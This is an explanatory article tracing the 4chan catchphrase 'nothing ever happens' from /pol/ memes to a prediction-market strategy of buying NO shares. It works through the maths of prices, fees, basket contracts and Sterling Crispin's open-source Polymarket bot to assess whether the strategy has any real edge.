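# "Nothing Ever Happens": how a 4chan catchphrase became a prediction-market betting strategy

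## The phrase "nothing ever happens", from 4chan to jokes about betting

"Nothing ever happens" is a catchphrase from /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous web forum 4chan. People post it when a war, a coup or a market crash seems imminent, to say that it will come to nothing, like the others before it. The phrase has since also become the name of a betting strategy for prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out according to whether a stated event occurs. The bettor buys the share that pays if a dramatic event does not occur, and waits. A trading bot and a series of contracts on the betting site Polymarket also use the name. The strategy assumes that prediction markets overprice dramatic events, which may or may not be true.

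### How a share works

A market on Polymarket typically concerns whether an event will happen by a deadline, such as an Iranian strike on Israel by 30 April. A YES share pays $1 if the event happens in time, a NO share pays $1 if it does not, and the losing share pays nothing. One YES share and one NO share are therefore always worth $1 together, and according to Polymarket's documentation, each dollar of collateral creates one such pair.

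The company does not set the price. Polymarket describes a new market in which one trader bids 60 cents for YES and another bids 40 cents for NO. The bids add up to a dollar, so the system matches them and hands each trader a share. Either can sell early to somebody else. Otherwise they wait for resolution, the official decision on how the market ended. Somebody proposes an outcome and posts a bond behind it, others get a period in which to object, and if anyone does, an outside arbitration system, UMA, decides. (Some newer Polymarket markets use other procedures.)

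Suppose a YES share costs p dollars and the event's true chance is q. The YES buyer collects q dollars on average, gaining q − p per share. The NO buyer pays 1 − p and collects 1 − q on average, gaining p − q. If the price differs from the true chance, one side has an edge, which is the amount by which the true chance that their share pays exceeds the price they paid. Manifold, another prediction site, gives the example of a market at 50% when the true chance is 60%. Each YES share then earns ten cents on average, so people who notice have a reason to buy until the price rises. This is why traders treat a price as a probability, and why Polymarket interprets a price of 65 cents as a chance of about 65%.

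The *Prediction Market FAQ* on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, uses the same reasoning to argue that either a prediction market is at least as good as the best expert over the long run, or anyone can get rich by betting with the expert against it. People who bet that nothing ever happens are in effect assuming the second possibility is true. If YES on some alarming event sells for 10 cents when the true chance is 6%, a NO share costs 90 cents and is worth 94, so the buyer makes an average of four cents a share until enough others do the same.

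A price can also sit well away from what most traders think. In the benchmark model of *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), trader i believes the chance is qᵢ and buys λᵢ(qᵢ − p) YES shares, where λᵢ measures how heavily that trader bets and a negative result means betting against the event. The purchases have to balance, which forces the price to

p = (λ₁q₁ + λ₂q₂ + …) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …),

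an average of beliefs weighted by money. Take nine traders who put the chance of a coup at 5%, and a tenth who puts it at 25% and bets nine times as heavily as each of the others. Their average opinion is 7%, but the price is 15 cents. The paper offers the formula as a benchmark only, since differences in budget and in attitude to risk can pull the price elsewhere. It also finds that voters who trade differ a good deal from voters at large.

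Buyers also may not pay the percentage shown on the screen. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, so a market with a bid of 34 cents and an offer of 40 cents shows 37%, but someone who wants a YES share immediately pays 40 cents. That three-cent difference is large for a bettor hoping to earn four cents a share.

### Real money, play money and scores

Polymarket's users bet real money, in the form of a token worth a dollar. Manifold works in much the same way, but its users risk only their standing. Each user starts with 1,000 units of mana, a play currency that nobody can convert to cash. Manifold still used play money in November 2026, when its market *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)* carried the words "free to play with play money" beside a link to MNX, a spin-off exchange where people trade on the same quantity with real money.

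People disagree about whether play money makes forecasts worse. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, argues that these markets don't need real stakes. He cites an experiment he ran more than twenty years ago, in which real-money and play-money markets on American football games were about equally accurate. He has made his living from prediction markets for 25 years, so he has an interest in the answer. Even if he is right, a record from Manifold could at most show that a crowd overprices dramatic events, not that anyone would have made money betting against them.

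Metaculus describes itself as similar to a prediction market but ultimately not one, and its forecasters don't buy anything. They enter a probability, the site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and everyone receives a score once the outcome is known. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* starts with a naive rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, then rejects it because it is not "proper". A proper rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really believe.

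Under the naive rule, someone who thinks a coup has a 5% chance and states the probability r expects a score of 0.05r + 0.95(1 − r), or 0.95 − 0.9r, which is highest when r is zero. They would do best to call the coup impossible, and to do the same for every other unlikely event. Under a proper rule, they would do best to state their actual estimate of 5%.

| | Polymarket | Manifold | Metaculus |
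|---|---|---|---|
| What a participant puts in | Real money | Mana (play money) | A probability |
| Source of the displayed figure | Midpoint of best bid and best offer, or the last trade if they are over 10 cents apart | Trades against other users and an automated market maker | Median of forecasts, with more weight on recent ones |
| Reward for being right | $1 per winning share | 1 mana per winning share | A better score |
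| Who settles the outcome | A proposer, then UMA if someone objects | Usually the person who created the market | Metaculus administrators |

### The phrase on /pol/ and Twitter, 2014 to 2023

The main record of the phrase is *Nothing Ever Happens*, an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme. The oldest post it cites dates from 26 July 2014, when an anonymous user of 4chan's /pol/ board complained that nothing ever happens and added "please god make something happen". The user was expressing boredom, not making a prediction. On 4 April 2015 another user, disappointed that Russia had not blown up a volcano, wrote "you guys are right nothing ever happens". The words "you guys" suggest that others on the board were already using the phrase regularly.

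Know Your Meme cites both posts by their numbers in 4plebs, a public archive of 4chan. The Daily Dot, a news site about internet culture, also dates the usage to around 2014, but it cites no early posts of its own, so it adds little corroboration. July 2014 is only the earliest known use. Know Your Meme writes "at least as early as", and older posts may well exist. The phrase is also everyday English. A character in the 1932 film *Grand Hotel* says it, and the Scottish band Del Amitri had a hit song with that title in 1990.

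By 8 September 2017 the complaint had become a slogan, and a /pol/ user posted an image with the text "Daily reminder: nothing ever happens". Another post, on 22 April 2021, was titled "Every single happening has been CANCELLED". "Happening" is the board's word for a world-shaking event. It comes from an older meme with the opposite message, "It's Happening", which greets breaking news as the start of something enormous, often with a picture of the American congressman Ron Paul. The Daily Dot traces those memes to 2009, two years before /pol/ opened. The 2021 post set a very high bar for what counts as something happening. Its list of happenings that had supposedly changed nothing included the death of Jeffrey Epstein, the George Floyd protests and the COVID-19 pandemic, which had killed millions.

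/pol/ users sometimes pair the phrase with "nothingburger", slang for something that turns out to be insignificant. "Nothingburger" usually describes news that has already broken, while people say "nothing ever happens" as readily about future events as about past ones.

The phrase became associated with Chudjak, a cartoon character modelled on the far-right mass murderer Patrick Crusius, on 2 March 2022, when an anonymous user posted a GIF of the character. Russia had begun its full-scale invasion of Ukraine six days earlier. The GIF spread on /pol/ and elsewhere over the following year, and people were using the phrase on Twitter by March 2023. In June 2023, Wagner Group mercenaries marched on Moscow and turned back within a day or so. A tweet with the phrase from @AltHistCody received more than 6,200 likes in two weeks.

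### "I'm all in"

The joke did not involve betting until 5 April 2024, four days after an air strike on Iran's consulate in Damascus. That day, a news account on X (formerly Twitter) quoted Iran's defence minister as saying, "The decision to take revenge on Israel has been made." According to Know Your Meme's *All In on Nothing Happens* (2024), the user @anchover_ responded the same day with an AI-generated picture of a muscular man at a casino table, with "Nothing ever happens" on his shirt, and the caption "I'm all in". The post got over 7,300 likes within a day.

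Iran attacked on 13 April. @anchover_ followed up with a caption that Know Your Meme quotes as "I'm not 200k in debt". The "not" is probably a mistake for "now", since The Daily Dot describes the post as a joke about being massively in debt. Neither source mentions a real trade.

Four days later, the user @Marcus_cel posted a two-panel comic in which a screaming character tells Chudjak that a nuclear bomb has just dropped, and Chudjak replies that it's nothing and that he is all in. This version did better than the original, with 15,000 likes in four months. Chudjak bets after the event, when only its importance is in dispute, whereas the man at the casino table had bet before it.

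Both pictures became stock replies to alarming news. @Marcus_cel made a version about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in May, and in June another user claimed a win when a coup in Bolivia collapsed. On 31 July *The New York Times* reported that Iran's Supreme Leader had ordered a direct strike on Israel in response to the assassination of the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh in Tehran, and @anchover_ wrote "I'm all in again". The meme peaked in August, as the strike did not come when people expected it and stock markets rebounded from a sharp fall.

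### What a bettor can and cannot bet on

People use the phrase in three ways. Some use it as it was used in 2014, to complain that history has stalled and the world is boring. Others use it to predict that a particular event in the news will fizzle. In a third use, unrelated to /pol/, members of a Reddit forum say it sarcastically to mock people who refuse to believe ordinary anecdotes, as if nothing had ever happened to anyone.

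Bettors can use the phrase only as a forecast, because the complaint has no deadline and no test. In its advice to question writers, Metaculus calls "When will the United States collapse?" a poor, ambiguous question and prefers one about the country's score in a named report for a named year. It compares a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract, which people should be able to read the same way before and after the event.

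The attack of April 2024 shows how much depends on such terms. Iran fired some three hundred drones and missiles at Israel, its first direct attack on the country from Iranian soil. Israel and its allies shot down nearly all of them, and no general war followed that month. @anchover_ joked about having lost, which is fair if the attack itself counts as something happening. Anyone who judged by what came of it could fairly call the same night a win for the slogan. A holder of NO shares can't choose between these readings. In a market on whether Iran would strike Israeli territory by 30 April, the NO shares would have ended worthless, however little damage the missiles did. In a market on whether the two countries would be in a full-scale war by that date, with a workable definition of one, they would have paid a dollar each.

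One of the August posts mixes the two kinds of statement in a single list. Its writer went "all in" on the Japanese markets stabilising, the Ayatollah backing off, and riots in Britain changing "literally" nothing. The first two could be turned into contracts with a little drafting, but the third could not. A contract on the Ayatollah backing off would also need a deadline, which the post does not give. Iran struck Israel again on 1 October 2024, so NO shares on a strike by the end of August would have paid in full, while NO shares with a year-end deadline would have paid nothing.

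## How forecasters and Polymarket took up the phrase

On 9 September 2025, Polymarket's newsletter, *The Oracle* (2025), published a profile of Peter Wildeford titled "#3 Top Forecaster: 'Nothing Ever Happens'". Wildeford helps lead two research organisations, Rethink Priorities and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*, he came first out of 2,975 participants in the blog's 2025 forecasting contest with Metaculus and won about $100.

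Bayesian Fox's blog post *Top forecaster Peter Wildeford was interviewed and explained his heuristics* (2025) summarises Wildeford's method. He bets against dramatic predictions because most don't come true and people overestimate the chance of exciting but unlikely events. He also keeps a network of people who know particular subjects, and averages what they tell him. When Israel attacked Iran, he talked to three people with good track records on the Middle East and looked for what their answers had in common. "I add very little of my own value," he said. He also tries to recognise when he knows too little and should bow out. Someone who averages the views of good experts might do well in a contest without any slogan, so Wildeford's win is weak evidence for "Nothing Ever Happens".

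Wildeford does not apply "nothing ever happens" to every question. On social media, Wildeford (2025) advertised the interview as an explanation of "why all your hot takes are probably wrong". The same month, he published an essay in his newsletter, *The Power Law*, on whether superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and in its subtitle he urged readers to be "at least a little doomy about AI" (Wildeford, 2025). His best-known win on Polymarket came from research into a single case. The Right Side of Maybe, a forecasting podcast, credits him with triple-digit percentage returns from a forecast about the *Ever Given*, the container ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021.

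### Domer on the price of a Taiwan invasion

In *Betting on Chaos*, Schneider and Ottinger (2025) interviewed Domer, a professional bettor, for the newsletter ChinaTalk that July. Domer had traded on prediction markets since 2007 and was Polymarket's biggest trader by volume. At the time, Polymarket's price for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2025 was 8%. Domer thought this was too high, partly for reasons unrelated to a taste for drama.

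People who buy NO can't use their money until the market resolves, unless they sell. They could have put it in government bonds, so they want some return for waiting, even on a sure thing. So nobody bothers to push the price of an impossible event down to zero. Domer guessed that a market on aliens invading the United States would trade at about 4%, and one on the return of Jesus at about 2.5%. He said traders usually earn two or three percentage points more over a year than US bonds pay. Treasury bills then paid about 3.9%, so the usual annual return was roughly 6.5%.

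This gives a way to correct a price. If YES costs p and traders want a return of r by the deadline, the chance that the price implies is

q = 1 − (1 − p)(1 + r).

The Taiwan market had five months left, so r was about 2.7%, and a price of 8 cents implied a chance of about 5.5%. Domer put the real odds at 4 to 5% and called even that "still way too high", so he seems to have believed the true chance was lower. If it was 5.5%, a NO share bought at 92 cents was worth 94.5 cents on average, and the expected gain of 2.5 cents was just the normal return on money tied up for five months.

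China did not invade in 2025, and the NO shares paid out. This doesn't show whether 8% was too high, because an event with an 8% chance usually doesn't happen. According to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, people eventually traded $15 million on the question. Domer had worried about a dispute over the rules if China took an uninhabited islet, but the market's terms excluded uninhabited islands.

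Domer also said that predicting events is fairly easy for people who know the field, but that he finds it harder to avoid betting against things that are more likely than they look. That warning applies to people who buy NO out of habit. After Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024, some traders saw no chance that Biden would leave the presidential race and staked their whole accounts on him staying in. Domer thought the bet looked "sketchy", and Biden withdrew the next month.

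### Buterin and markets in "crazy mode"

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described a similar approach in a 2026 interview with the Singapore-based outlet Foresight News. He looks for markets in "crazy mode" and bets that "crazy things won't happen", according to the translation quoted in DL News' *How Vitalik Buterin made $70,000 on Polymarket*. One of his examples was a market on whether Trump would win the Nobel Peace Prize. Bitcoinist's *Ethereum Co-Founder Buterin Netted $70,000 On Polymarket Last Year, Here's How* reports that he put in $440,000, so his 2025 profit of $70,000 was a return of about 16%.

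DL News presented this as proof that being boring "has never been so profitable". But the S&P 500 index of large American companies also rose by about 16% in 2025. Buterin himself reported both figures for his bets, and a yearly total doesn't show how much risk he took. He could have made 16% by buying NO at 86 cents and winning once, or by buying at 96 cents and winning about four times in a row, reinvesting everything each time.

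Buterin also has to judge when a market is in "crazy mode", since his description doesn't tie the term to a price or a category of event. Wildeford chooses which experts to trust, and Domer reads the rules and learns which reporters exaggerate. They all use judgement about where the crowd has gone wrong, whereas the bot named after the phrase buys NO on almost everything below a price cap, the highest price it will pay.

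The difference shows in the forecasts that the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, described in UnHerd. Its forecasters say they correctly expected no significant war between India and Pakistan in 2025, no devastating bird flu pandemic, and no lasting oil shock from the conflict between Israel and Iran. They also say they noticed the growing risk of American involvement in Venezuela weeks before the mainstream press. Someone who applied the slogan to every headline would have matched them on the first three and missed Venezuela. (India and Pakistan did exchange strikes for several days that May, so the word "significant" matters here.)

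Zucker's *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* accepts the phrase as a reasonable default for most questions on most days, but objects to applying it to events without much precedent. In January 2020, the news site Vox asked on Twitter whether the new coronavirus would become a deadly pandemic, and answered no. Zucker argues that experts tend to wait for proof in such cases, though even a 10% chance of disaster would justify preparing.

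Zucker and the bettors disagree about who misjudges the odds of dramatic events. Zucker thinks that commentators underrate the odds and that prediction markets correct them, because traders lose money when they are wrong. He says that events priced at 70% on Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi happen about 70% of the time. If prices are that accurate at every level, buying NO has no edge. Commentators could still underrate the odds while traders overrate them, but Zucker's argument doesn't support the claim about traders.

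### Manifold, Metaculus and LK-99

There is little evidence that traders on Manifold or forecasters on Metaculus took up the phrase as a strategy. Wildeford's contest win links the phrase to Metaculus, but only through him. The forecasts Zucker cites are evidence against it. When 269 Metaculus forecasters were asked which of five futures AI will have brought by 2050, they gave only about a 10% chance to the one in which progress fizzles out.

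These forecasters did not lean towards "nothing" on Taiwan either. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* has stood at 32%. Domer guessed 25% for a hypothetical 2030 market. The Manifold market will resolve the same way as the matching Metaculus question, so its traders are betting on Metaculus' definition of an invasion.

In July 2023, researchers in South Korea claimed that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure, which would have been an enormous discovery. People bet on whether other laboratories would confirm it. Within weeks, most attempts to replicate the result had failed, and buying NO turned out to be right. The case fits "nothing ever happens" well in hindsight, but there is no evidence that the people who bet against LK-99 used the phrase.

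Metaculus has no shares to buy, so "betting on nothing" there can only mean entering a lower probability than everyone else. The site bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Suppose the others say 10% and a believer in the slogan says 5%. If the event doesn't happen, the believer gains ln(0.95/0.90), or about 0.05, on the others. If it does happen, the believer loses ln(0.10/0.05), or about 0.69, to them. The lower forecast therefore scores better on average only if the true chance is below about 7%. Someone who habitually halves every number will score badly wherever the others were roughly right.

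### Polymarket's basket contracts

Polymarket made the phrase tradable with its "Nothing Ever Happens" markets. Each is a basket contract that covers a list of events and pays YES only if none of them occurs. Someone who believes the slogan therefore buys YES, whereas in an ordinary market they would buy NO. Polymarket avoided this confusion in the February 2026 edition by naming the outcomes "Something" and "Nothing".

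The 2026 edition lists thirteen events:

- Trump leaves the presidency
- China invades Taiwan
- Xi Jinping leaves power
- The United States invades Iran
- The Iranian regime falls
- Bitcoin reaches $1 million or falls to $10,000
- Jeffrey Epstein turns out to be alive
- Republicans hold the presidency, the House and a supermajority in the Senate
- Russia invades a NATO country
- Trump acquires Greenland
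- An earthquake of magnitude 9.0 or above
- A major volcanic eruption
- A major meteor strike

Each event on the list is unlikely, but with thirteen of them there is a good chance that something happens. If each had an independent 4% chance, the chance that none occurred would be 59% (0.96^13).

The events aren't independent. An American invasion of Iran, for example, would make the fall of the regime more likely. When events cluster like this, there are more years in which nothing on the list happens. With the same 4% chance for each event, the chance of "nothing" ranges from 48%, if no two ever happened in the same year, to 96%, if all thirteen always happened together. The February edition's ten conditions included an American strike on Iran and the end of Ali Khamenei's time as Supreme Leader. According to Gambling and the Law, the bombing on 28 February, the last day that counted, met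 both conditions.

A basket also magnifies small mistakes in price. Suppose traders price each of the thirteen events at a 4% chance when the true chance is 3%, and the events are independent. A NO share on a single event costs 96 cents and is worth 97, a gain of about 1%. A YES share in the basket costs 59 cents and is worth 67, a gain of about 14%. But the basket buyer loses the whole stake if any event occurs, which would happen about a third of the time. If only one event occurred, someone who held a separate NO share on each of the thirteen would lose only the stake on that event.

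The series goes back at least to an edition that ended on 30 April 2025. Struct shows about $1 million traded on that edition. Some later editions ended as follows.

| Edition | Deadline | Conditions | Amount traded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 31 July 2025 | 5 | $316,000 | Nothing |
| November | 30 November 2025 | 6 | About $2 million | Nothing |
| Jerome Powell | 31 March 2026 | 3 | $253,000 | Nothing |
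| US Strike | 31 March 2026 | 5 | $290,000 | Something |

The lists on Struct often stretch the meaning of the phrase. In July 2025, an ordinary interest rate cut by the Federal Reserve would have counted as something happening. The November list included "The US Government stays shut down". The government had been closed since 1 October, so "nothing" could win only if it reopened, which it did on 12 November. A nuclear edition listed the detonation of a nuclear weapon alongside Trump saying a racial slur.

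The Jerome Powell edition was a bet on whether the chair of the Federal Reserve would leave that post, face federal charges or be arrested. None of this happened by the deadline, and Struct shows the last trades at 99.9 cents for YES. The US Strike edition covered American strikes on five countries, including Iran, and Struct shows its last trades at 99.9 cents for NO. An Iran Strike edition with a deadline of 31 January had ended at 100 cents for YES, according to Orrery's *The market moved*, from another site that tracks these markets. Someone who bet YES on both strike editions would have won in January and lost a few weeks later.

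Unclear endings can tie up bettors' money for months. The March 2026 edition would resolve to "Something" if James Talarico and John Cornyn both became their parties' Senate candidates in Texas. Its rules, which the trading site Accrue reproduces, let the market stay open until both parties' primaries had a definite result. In mid-May, six weeks after the nominal deadline, "Nothing" still traded at 62 cents on Orrery.

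The price of "nothing" in the full-year 2026 edition was 49.5% in mid-March, according to the tracker PolyPulse, and 62% on 18 May, according to Orrery. By August, it was 82% on Polymarket, with $736,086 traded. The price would have risen somewhat even without news, because each quiet day leaves less time for a listed event to happen. If traders had seen the same risk in each remaining day as they did in March, the price would have reached about 58% on 18 May and at most 75% by the end of August. The rest of the rise suggests that they had come to think the listed events were less likely. The May figure is approximate, since people had traded just $200 in the previous day and the best bid and offer were five cents apart.

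### The Blockworks column

In May 2025, before any of these interviews, the crypto news site Blockworks published *Why investors should say 'no' more often*, which calls "nothing ever happens" a "modestly viral meme" and argues that people bet on things happening far too often. It cites research on horse racing in which bets at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost 61% of the money staked, compared with 23% for bets placed at random. It also mentions that month's basket contract, then at 78% for "nothing", and suggests that "nothing" might still be a good bet.

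The column's Polymarket evidence is weaker. It cites a 4% price on Canada becoming an American state by the end of 2025 as a sign that betting NO could be profitable. A NO share bought at 96 cents would have earned about 4% over seven and a half months, close to the going rate that Domer described for money tied up on a sure thing. So the price could have been 4% even if every trader thought the event impossible.

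Blockworks also mixes two meanings of the phrase. It notes that US stocks were unchanged on the year despite dramatic tariff news, and says traders who bet on nothing happening would have done very well. That is true of bets on stock prices staying steady, but the tariffs did happen, and anyone who held NO shares on whether Trump would announce them lost.

The Blockworks column says that one Polymarket bettor "recently made about $2.1 million betting 'no' on seemingly everything". It doesn't name the bettor, give a source for the figure, or say how much the bettor staked and over how long.

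## How the strategy of buying NO works

The popular argument for buying NO is that most prediction markets resolve NO. When the artist and programmer Sterling Crispin released a trading bot called Nothing Ever Happens in April 2026, he asked, "Why predict the future when 73.4% of all Polymarkets resolve as No?" According to Protos' *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket*, Polymarket's own accuracy page showed at the time that 73.3% of all resolved markets had resolved NO.

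The argument leaves out the price. If a NO share costs p and pays a dollar with probability q, the buyer's average return on each dollar staked is

(q − p) / p.

If NO wins 73.3% of the time, a NO share bought at 65 cents returns 12.8% on average, one bought at 75 cents loses 2.3%, and one bought at 90 cents loses 18.6%. On a hundred shares bought at 75 cents, the winners make about $18.33 and the losers cost $20.03, so Protos, a crypto news site, is wrong to conclude from the same case that the winnings "barely" cover the losses.

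After his post went viral, Crispin added that the bot has to buy below 73 cents to profit in the long run. So the argument also assumes that NO sells for less than its true chance of paying.

The NO rate is not evidence for that premise, because most markets can resolve NO even when every price is exactly right. For example, if 60 of 100 correctly priced markets have NO at 90 cents and 40 have it at 48 cents, about 54 of the first group and 19 of the second will resolve NO, or 73 in all. Yet nobody could expect to make money by buying NO in any of them. A bot with a price cap of 65 cents would buy only the 48-cent shares, and about 48% of those would pay out, compared with 73% across all 100 markets.

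### Why the 73.3% may not apply

Much of the NO rate comes from how Polymarket divides its questions. It lists an election with twenty candidates as twenty yes/no markets, and nineteen of them resolve NO whoever wins. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) covers 2,189 events on the highest temperature in a given city on a given day, which Polymarket had split into 21,697 contracts, one for each temperature range. Only one range per event can win, so about 90% of the contracts had to resolve NO.

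They also tested buying NO on unlikely temperatures, those with YES at 10 cents or less, 30 to 48 hours before the day's peak. In July 2026, 97.8% of these NO shares paid out. The strategy still lost 0.13% before fees, because the shares cost about 98 cents each.

Deadlines can have a similar effect. If Polymarket lists the same event with a deadline at the end of each month from May to December, and it happens in December, seven markets resolve NO and one resolves YES. The wording of the question also affects the share of NOs. A market on whether a president will leave office usually resolves NO, while one on whether the president will stay would usually resolve YES, even though both are bets on the same thing.

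Crispin's bot skips grouped markets such as elections, so it can't buy many of the shares that raise the site's NO rate. It also skips sports markets, which may lower that rate. The NO rate for the markets it buys in could therefore be well above or below 73.3%.

The rate of NO outcomes may also depend on how long the markets run, since people may open short markets when something is about to be decided. If the true chance of NO in those markets were only 50%, a share bought at 65 cents would lose 23% on average.

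A low price may also mean that other traders know something the buyer doesn't. Every NO share at 65 cents has a YES share at 35 cents on the other side. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), by the research group Anti-Corruption Data Collective, reports that 14% of Polymarket bets at 35 cents or less won overall, but 52% did in markets about military and defence matters. Of the low-priced bets placed in the last twelve hours before those military and defence markets closed, more won than lost. Some of these bettors may just have read the news faster than everyone else. But the catchphrase is mostly about these markets, and someone who buys NO in them without following the news is trading against people who do, and perhaps against insiders.

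### Crispin's bot

Crispin, who used to do research at Apple, published the bot's code on 12 April 2026 for anyone to use. It works as follows:

1. The bot scans Polymarket for standalone yes/no markets and ignores sports. Polymarket's software also stores a question such as "Who will win game six?" as a yes/no bet, although NO there only means that the other team wins.
2. It checks what a NO share costs in each market. If the price is no higher than the cap, which Crispin set at 65 cents, it buys.
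3. Each purchase uses 2% of the account.
4. It holds the shares until the market resolves, and records them so that it can carry on after a restart.

By default, the bot only simulates trades. Users have to turn on three settings before it places real orders, according to Open Skill Index's installation guide, *nothing-ever-happens-polymarket-bot*. The disclaimer in Crispin's documentation begins "FOR ENTERTAINMENT ONLY", as quoted by FeedBagel, a site that summarises web pages. Crispin has called the bot more or less a meme, with no risk management.

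The bot never estimates how likely an event is. It chooses markets almost entirely by the price cap, so any profit has to come from people who sell NO for too little. Crispin wrote that the bot checks for new markets where NO costs closer to 50 cents. This is the most plausible part of the design, because in a market's first minutes someone may offer shares at about that price without having thought much about the question, and a fast buyer could take them. But other people can write bots that do the same, and the more of them there are, the sooner those offers disappear.

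### Copies that buy NO at 5 cents

Other people adapted the bot and changed the cap, in some cases so much that the bot followed a different strategy. ClawHub's *Polymarket Nothing Ever Happens*, an add-on for AI agents that credits Crispin's code, buys NO at 5 cents or less, according to its description. Open Skill Index's example settings have a cap of 8 cents.

If NO costs 5 cents, YES costs about 95, so the add-on bets against events that traders consider almost certain, such as the passage of a bill that already has the votes. According to its description, a 5-cent share pays 20 times its cost if it wins, and "nothing happens" much more than 5% of the time. The second claim is true of markets in general, but not necessarily of those where NO has fallen to 5 cents. The price usually falls that low because the event is about to happen or already has.

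These bets sometimes win. In August 2026, Polymarket and Kalshi both gave Francesca Hong roughly a 95% chance of winning the Wisconsin governor's primary, and she lost by less than half a percentage point (Fortune, 2026). A 5-cent NO share on Hong paid a dollar, though the add-on would probably have missed this bet, since it also skips grouped markets. A buyer at that price needs one such upset in every twenty bets to break even. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) finds that shares costing 30 cents or less have lost money on average, which counts against cheap NO shares as well as cheap YES shares.

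An automated audit on ClawHub, dated 10 May 2026, found that the default cap in the add-on's code was 10 cents, twice the advertised figure. It also found a note in the package's files describing the add-on as an "entertainment-only strategy" that was not meant for publication on ClawHub.

### What the press reported

Protos' headline claims that Crispin "keeps losing money", but the article doesn't establish whether the bot made or lost money. It gives no trading record, and its only figure for the bot is the $2,859 portfolio in a screenshot from Crispin's original post, which Protos describes as mostly for demonstration. Crispin had warned followers not to expect profits, but that warning doesn't show that the bot lost money.

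Protos also claims that betting NO and walking away "outperforms most of the platform's users". It cites an analysis by the researcher Andrey Sergeenkov, which found that 84.1% of 2.5 million Polymarket wallets had lost money. This shows that most users lose, but not how a NO buyer would have done. The article also reports that something happened in the Jerome Powell basket contract, but the final prices on Struct show that "nothing" won.

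### Buying NO at 95 cents

Many people who bet according to the slogan are more cautious than Crispin's bot. They buy NO on very unlikely events, at perhaps 95 cents a share, and expect to win nearly every time. Each win earns 5 cents and each loss costs 95, so one loss cancels 19 wins. The same is true of any share bought at 95 cents, including a YES share on Hong in Wisconsin.

A run of wins is weak evidence that a bettor who buys NO has an edge. Suppose NO costs 95 cents but its true chance of paying is only 93%, so the bettor loses about 2% on average. If the markets are independent, the bettor still has a 23% chance of winning the first twenty bets.

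The buyer also has to wait for the money, so a cautious NO buyer should consider the deadline almost as carefully as the event. 52-week Treasury bills sold at a yield of 3.989% at an auction on 15 April 2025, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Auction Results* (2025). A 95-cent NO share with a year to run beats that yield only if the true chance of the event is below about 1.2%. With a month to run, the chance only has to be below about 4.7%.

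### The bet against Christ's return

The best-known bet of this kind was on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. Traders put about $3.3 million into the Polymarket question over the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Jesus Christ's Second Coming* (2026) reports that people who bought NO around Easter, when interest in the question peaked, earned an annualised 5.5% before fees.

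Easter fell on 20 April, so these buyers waited a little over eight months and earned about 3.8%, which means they paid roughly 96 cents a share. Treasury bills at the April yield would have earned about 2.8% over the same period, so a $1,000 bet against the Second Coming earned about $10 more than the same amount in Treasury bills. The difference is 1.5 percentage points a year, less than the two or three points that Domer, the professional bettor, described as normal.

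So the price of YES doesn't show that traders took the Second Coming seriously. Neyman (2025), in *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year*, calculated that a trader pushing the price down from 3% to 1% by buying NO would have had to leave more than $1 million on Polymarket until the end of the year. The trader could have won over $13,000, a return of about 1%.

Neyman also asked why anyone bought YES. A friend who trades on Polymarket suggested that YES buyers were betting on other traders' need for cash. Before a big event, people who hold NO want their money back to bet on it. If they all sell at once, NO falls, YES rises, and the YES holders can sell at a profit even if the Messiah is no more likely to appear. This had happened before in the market on whether Kamala Harris would win Kentucky, a safe Republican state. YES traded at around 0.3% in late October 2024 and rose to about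 1.5% on election day, because NO holders wanted money for other bets. People who had bought YES in October could sell for five times what they paid.

NO buyers who have to sell early can therefore lose money even if the event never happens. In 2026 Polymarket also had a market on whether the odds of Christ's return would rise above 5%. According to Gizmodo, people who had bet on that market pushed up the odds of Christ's return to try to win, so anyone who sold NO then got a worse price.

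Polymarket partly compensates traders for the wait in some long-running markets. It offered a reward of 4% a year on the value of positions in listed markets, including those on whether Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would leave office before 2027. The company can change the rate, and the list doesn't include the question about Christ.

Davies (2026) pointed out in *Betting on Jesus Can Save You From Insiders* that traders in the Christ market could be fairly sure nobody had inside information. This made the market unusually safe in one respect, since traders can't assume the same when betting on an air strike.

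### Fees, thin markets and disputed endings

Polymarket charges a fee to traders who accept an existing offer. Pine Analytics' *Polymarket Fee Rollout* describes how the company extended fees to most categories on 30 March 2026, two weeks before Crispin released the bot. The formula that Polymarket gives for the fee on each share is

f × p × (1 − p),

where f depends on the category. Until 20 November 2026, when new rates were due to take effect, f was 0.04 for politics, 0.05 for culture and weather, 0.07 for crypto, and zero for geopolitics.

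On a political market, the fee for a NO share at 65 cents was 0.91 cents, or 1.4% of the stake. At 95 cents the fee was 0.19 cents, which would still take almost a fifth of a one-cent edge. Markets on wars and invasions had no fee, which suits people who bet on the slogan. Traders can also avoid the fee by posting their own offer and waiting for someone to accept it, but they risk buying just after bad news, when people are keenest to sell NO shares.

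The gap between bids and offers can cost more than the fee. If the screen shows NO at 95 cents but the cheapest share on offer costs 96, a win earns 4 cents instead of 5, and one loss cancels 24 wins instead of 19. The bots look for obscure markets, where few people trade and the gaps tend to be wide. ClawHub's add-on accepts markets with $100 of trading in the past day and stakes $5 at a time. Someone who tried to stake $5,000 in such a market would use up the cheap offers and push the price up.

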